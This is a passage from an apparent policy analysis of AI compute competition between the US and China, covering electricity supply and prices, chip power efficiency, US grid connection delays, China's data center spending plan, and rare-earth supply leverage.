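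These capacity figures overstate how much power China can use, because solar panels produce nothing at night. Chinese power plants ran for an average of 2,406 hours in the first ten months of 2026, about a third of the time, according to Yicai's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦* (2026). That was 214 fewer than in the same months of 2025. Part of the drop came from the growing share of solar panels, which run for fewer hours than coal plants. But large producers' output rose only 1.8%, much less than capacity, so China probably had more idle plants as well.

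China used more than 10 trillion kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity in 2025, according to S&P Global. It can send up to 370 GW between provinces, partly over 46 ultra-high-voltage lines. American suppliers sold 2.8 trillion kWh in the first eight months of 2026, an annual rate of about 4.2 trillion. EIA's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026) puts the average price for American industrial customers at 9.64 cents per kWh in August, up 7.3% from a year earlier. Commercial customers, which include many data centers, paid 14.47 cents.

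American data centers took up about 5% of the country's grid capacity in 2025, according to the insurance broker Howden, cited in *A ‘mismatch in timing’* (Arshad, 2026). Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projects that they could use as much as 12% of US electricity by 2028, up from 1.9% in 2018.

Huawei's production gives a rough idea of how much new power demand China's domestic AI chips create. If Huawei made two million chips in 2026, the high estimate used earlier, and each needed 2 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling, they would need 4 GW. That is about 1% of the generating capacity China added in a year.

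### More chips instead of better ones

Jensen Huang told Patel that cheap electricity would make up for weaker Chinese chips. He suggested that China could link four or ten times as many of them, and said it had fully powered data centers standing empty. Huang argued that performance per watt doesn't matter if power is free, whereas Nvidia has to keep improving it because American companies are short of power.

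Whether this works depends on which input runs out first. Suppose a country can get *N* chips and has power *P* to run them. If each chip needs power *w* and does *f* calculations per second, the country's total computing power is

*f* × (the smaller of *N* and *P*/*w*).

When power is scarce, *P*/*w* is the smaller number, so a chip that does the same work with half the power doubles the total. More power adds nothing when chips are scarce, because *N* is then the smaller number.

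Huang answered that China had plenty of chips too, but outside estimates of Huawei's output contradict this. Patel drew the opposite conclusion from China's energy supply. By his reasoning, China has so much power available that every chip it gets adds to its computing power, so cheap energy strengthens the case for withholding chips.

*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research firm Rhodium Group, estimates that by 2030 China could power 280 GW of data centers at 8 cents per kWh or less, while also meeting growing demand from the rest of its economy. That is more than twice the American figure. Much of the power could come from coal at first, because China has been adding about 100 GW of coal plants a year and most of them run well under half the time.

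The lower energy efficiency of Chinese hardware would offset much of this advantage. Huawei's CloudMatrix system needs about 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's 72-chip system for the same computing power, so 280 GW of Chinese data centers would provide about as much computing power as 110 GW of data centers with Nvidia chips. Goujon and colleagues conclude that this would still be enough to match total American compute in 2030.

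That conclusion depends on an April 2025 ratio comparing Huawei's Ascend 910C with Nvidia's GB200, and both companies have since moved to newer chips. If Nvidia improved faster and the ratio rose to 5, the same 280 GW would provide only as much computing as 56 GW used by Nvidia chips. At 2 kilowatts per chip, China would also need about 140 million Huawei chips to use that much power. In Rhodium's most optimistic scenario, Chinese factories could make enough processor dies for a little over 6 million chips in 2027, and the memory shortage could keep the number of finished chips well below that.

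### What cheap power saves per chip

Cheap electricity saves little compared with the price of a chip. A chip that draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, and runs all year uses 12,264 kWh (1.4 kW × 8,760 hours). That electricity costs $981 at 8 cents per kWh and $613 at 5 cents. If the chip costs $30,000 and lasts five years, the hardware costs $6,000 a year. The cheaper electricity saves $368 a year, about 5% of the combined cost of hardware and electricity.

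The 5 cents is an assumed Chinese price. The 8 cents is now below the American industrial average, so the table also includes a row at that average. The last row shows a set of Chinese chips that does the same work and costs the same to buy but needs 2.5 times as much power.

| | Price per kWh | Electricity per year | Hardware per year | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chip, average US industrial price | 9.64 cents | $1,182 | $6,000 | $7,182 |
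| Nvidia chip, cheaper US site | 8 cents | $981 | $6,000 | $6,981 |
| Nvidia chip in China | 5 cents | $613 | $6,000 | $6,613 |
| Chinese chips in China, same work | 5 cents | $1,533 | $6,000 | $7,533 |

A company using the Chinese chips would pay more for electricity than its American competitor, even though each kilowatt-hour costs about half as much. The Chinese electricity price would have to fall to about 3.9 cents per kilowatt-hour for the two bills to be equal. But total costs would be equal if the Chinese chips cost just 6% less to buy. Huang is therefore right that a country with enough power can get by with inefficient chips.

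The Chinese chips' inefficiency is a bigger problem for exports. At American power prices, they would use almost $3,000 of electricity a year. Goujon and colleagues expect data centers with Chinese chips to struggle in foreign markets where power is short, though China might offer solar or wind equipment as part of the deal.

Counting the whole server hardly changes the result. Including its share of the server and building, a Blackwell chip draws about 2.2 kilowatts. Its share of a $400,000 server costs $50,000, or $10,000 a year over five years. Electricity that is 3 cents per kilowatt-hour cheaper saves about $580 a year, or 6% of the annual hardware cost.

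Delays in getting power cost much more than high electricity prices. The $30,000 chip loses $500 in value every month, so leaving it idle for four months while its owner waits for power loses more than the 5-cent electricity would save in five years. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* reports that developers care far more about how soon they can get power than about its price.

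### Grid delays in the United States

Data centers in Northern Virginia, the world's largest market for them, wait up to seven years for power, according to CSIS. This is partly due to a shortage of power plants, and partly because the grid operator has to model how each new plant or data center would change power flows at peak demand and decide which lines need upgrading before it can connect. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) reports that the median new power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023.

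Operators mostly handle requests in the order they arrive, so developers apply early, sometimes for several sites at once. Developers have withdrawn 72% of the requests made since 2000. Each withdrawal can force the operator to repeat its studies for the projects further back in the queue.

Texas shows how large the queues have become. In October 2025, data centers there were seeking connections for 143.5 GW, though the state's main grid had never supplied more than 85.9 GW at once. By August 2026, the state faced an estimated 474 GW of requests (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). Developers will never build most of that. Governor Greg Abbott called for an audit of the queue, and the grid operator, ERCOT, delayed its review of applications.

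The Texas data center pause put 20% of planned US capacity at risk of delay, according to BloombergNEF analysts (Walton, 2026, *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk*). On 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to suspend data center permits until the audit was complete (Enerdata, 2026, *Texas (US) freezes data centre permits amid grid and resource concerns*). ERCOT expected to finish the audit by December (DCD, *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*).

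Martucci (2026) reports in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* that developers also face shortages of equipment and skilled labor. Huang told Patel that plumbers and electricians were the hardest bottleneck. An energy specialist at the insurance firm Marsh told Arshad that she expected 50% to 60% of data center projects to miss their developers' one-to-two-year schedules.

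Local opposition could slow construction further. On 3 November voters rejected data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026) reports an estimate by the energy analytics firm Orennia that the elections put 191 GW of planned capacity at new risk. Residents have some reason to worry about their bills. Arshad cites a Cornell University study of four grids that found data centers paid only 38% of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs tied to their growth in 2025.

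Companies can pay to avoid some of the delays. When xAI's data center in Memphis opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, so the company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines. Power from a company's own turbines usually costs more than grid power. But even at 20 cents per kWh, the chip in the example would use about $2,450 of electricity a year, less than half the $6,000 its hardware costs.

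Data centers can't all switch to off-grid power at once, because turbine makers have long backlogs. Howden calculated that data centers would have to get up to 58% of their power, about 110 GW, from off-grid sources by 2030 to keep their share of grid capacity at 5%. The firm considers that unlikely.

### When would power become the American limit?

Grid delays had not stopped the American buildout by mid-2026. The United States received 78% of the world's new AI computing power in the first half of the year. Power would become a tighter limit than chip supply if companies received more chips than they could connect.

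That could happen within a few years. The 6.75 million chips that McGuire expected Nvidia to make in 2026 would need about 15 GW, at 2.2 kilowatts each. If three-quarters of them went to the United States, those chips would need about 11 GW. American developers planned to add 86 GW of capacity in 2026, but 93% of it was solar, batteries and wind. The other 6 GW or so would come from plants that can generally run at any hour.

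Data centers can also draw on existing plants and on solar power stored in batteries, so these numbers do not prove there was a shortage in 2026. Much of the grid's capacity is unused outside peak hours. In 2024, 42% of capacity on the main Texas grid went unused half the time, so a data center that ran on its own generators at peak times could in principle connect without waiting for new lines.

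This room for growth will shrink if chip output keeps rising quickly, turbines remain scarce and states keep their pauses in place. Companies could then build more data centers abroad. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that Gulf states are offering energy and capital to attract them. China would gain on the United States only if it had many more chips by then, from either Huawei or Nvidia.

### The $295 billion plan

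The Chinese government wants data centers to use some of the country's surplus electricity. Damien Ma (2026) writes in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* that the government's energy plan for 2026 to 2030, published in June, calls for connecting data centers directly to clean power. The largest groups of data centers are in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, where wind and solar farms often produce more electricity than the grid can take.

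A data center that ran only on surplus wind and solar power, however, would leave its chips idle whenever that power ran short. If the chip in the example ran half the time, the hardware cost of each hour of work would double. Operators will therefore want steady power, which means coal or a lot of storage. China had more than 213 GW of grid-related storage in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 5 February 2026* (2026).

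On 9 June 2026 Bloomberg reported that China was preparing to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centers over five years, according to Reuters' *China Prepares $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026). The state-owned carriers China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the facilities and link them into a single network by 2028. At least 80% of the technology, including AI chips, would come from domestic suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*.

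The report came less than a month after the ban on the gaming card, but officials had already projected that sum in January 2025, at about 2 trillion yuan over five years, according to Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026). That is about $60 billion a year, while the largest American cloud companies were set to invest a combined $760 billion in 2026.

Goujon and colleagues found that American companies spent ten times as much on data centers as Chinese companies in 2025, up from five times in 2022 and 2023. Ma suggests that Chinese technology companies spend less partly because they can use state-backed data centers.

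The 80% target will matter more if Chinese factories can make enough chips and memory to meet it. Until they can, a larger budget may mostly raise the price of the few chips available.

### Where Chinese manufacturing leads

Goujon and colleagues divide the technology behind AI into eight layers and score each side from 0 to 4 based on market share. They count the other G7 countries, the rest of the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and a few others as American partners.

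| Layer | United States | Partners | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials, magnets and batteries | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Energy | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Semiconductors | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| AI models | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| Connectivity (such as mobile networks) | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Connected devices | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Digital applications and services | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

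The scores do not reliably show who has the best technology. China's 2.7 for AI models equals the combined score of the United States and its partners, even though, according to the same study, every model to advance the frontier on Epoch AI's index since 2023 was American. Adding up the scores for each layer would also be misleading, because strength in batteries cannot replace a missing processor.

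China builds grid equipment fast enough to open four ultra-high-voltage lines in a year, while American developers wait for transformers and turbines. Goujon and colleagues expect Japanese and South Korean manufacturers to relieve some of the American shortage. China also dominates battery production, and batteries make up 28% (about 24 GW) of the capacity American developers planned to add in 2026. A disruption in battery supplies could therefore slow the expansion of the US grid.

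China's strength in consumer electronics does not carry over to AI servers. The country accounted for 67% of laptop and tablet exports in 2023, but Taiwanese manufacturers assemble Nvidia's chips into servers. Chinese factories could probably assemble many more AI servers if they had the processors.

China's manufacturing capacity is most likely to give it an advantage in using AI through robots. Chinese companies make up an estimated 63% of the supply chain for humanoid robots. Morgan Stanley calculated that replacing all the Chinese parts in Tesla's Optimus robot would raise its cost from $46,000 to $131,000. Manufacturers in cities such as Shenzhen can get parts from nearby suppliers and quickly test new designs. In 2024, for the first time, most of the industrial robots installed in China came from Chinese suppliers.

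Robots also need less advanced chips than data centers do. A humanoid robot may contain about 1,000 simple chips for jobs such as controlling motors and managing power, and China produced 40% of the world's chips of these older types in 2025. The United States and its partners still have an edge in the AI software and processors that would let robots work on their own. Chinese companies could therefore lead in putting AI into factories while depending on cheaper, less capable models to run the machines.

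China's weakness is advanced chips, but the United States does not make most of them either. The United States scores 0.7 for semiconductors, barely more than China, while its partners score 2.5. The American lead in compute therefore depends on those partners.

### Rare earths and other materials

China's control of raw materials could slow American AI even if China got no more chips. China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, according to Goujon and colleagues. Rare earths are used in the strong magnets in electric motors, robots and chipmaking tools. China also produces about 79% of the world's germanium, which manufacturers need for the cores of fiber-optic cables. A rack of AI chips can require dozens of times as much of this cable as an ordinary server rack. Beijing restricted exports of germanium and gallium in 2023 in response to American chip controls.

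In October 2025 China's commerce ministry announced a rule resembling the American controls on foreign-made chips. Companies anywhere would need a Chinese license to trade magnets, or products containing them, across borders if Chinese dysprosium or terbium, two rare earths, made up as little as 0.1% of the materials. Nearly all such magnets contain one or the other, and China refines almost all of both. Beijing postponed the rule for a year as part of a trade truce in November 2025, but Goujon and colleagues still considered it a threat in August 2026.

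Beijing could not enforce such a rule on every product, but it could choose a few important targets. If the MATCH Act cut off service for Chinese chip factories, for example, Beijing could restrict the tungsten, molybdenum or magnets that toolmakers need. That possibility gives Washington a reason to hesitate over the controls that could limit Chinese chip production the most.

Using this leverage would also weaken it over time. Foreign companies would have more reason to pay for mines and refineries outside China, much as American controls gave Chinese factories a reason to try domestic tools. But the International Energy Agency estimates that a new rare earth mine outside China takes about eight years to develop, so American companies will probably keep depending on Chinese supplies through the end of the decade.
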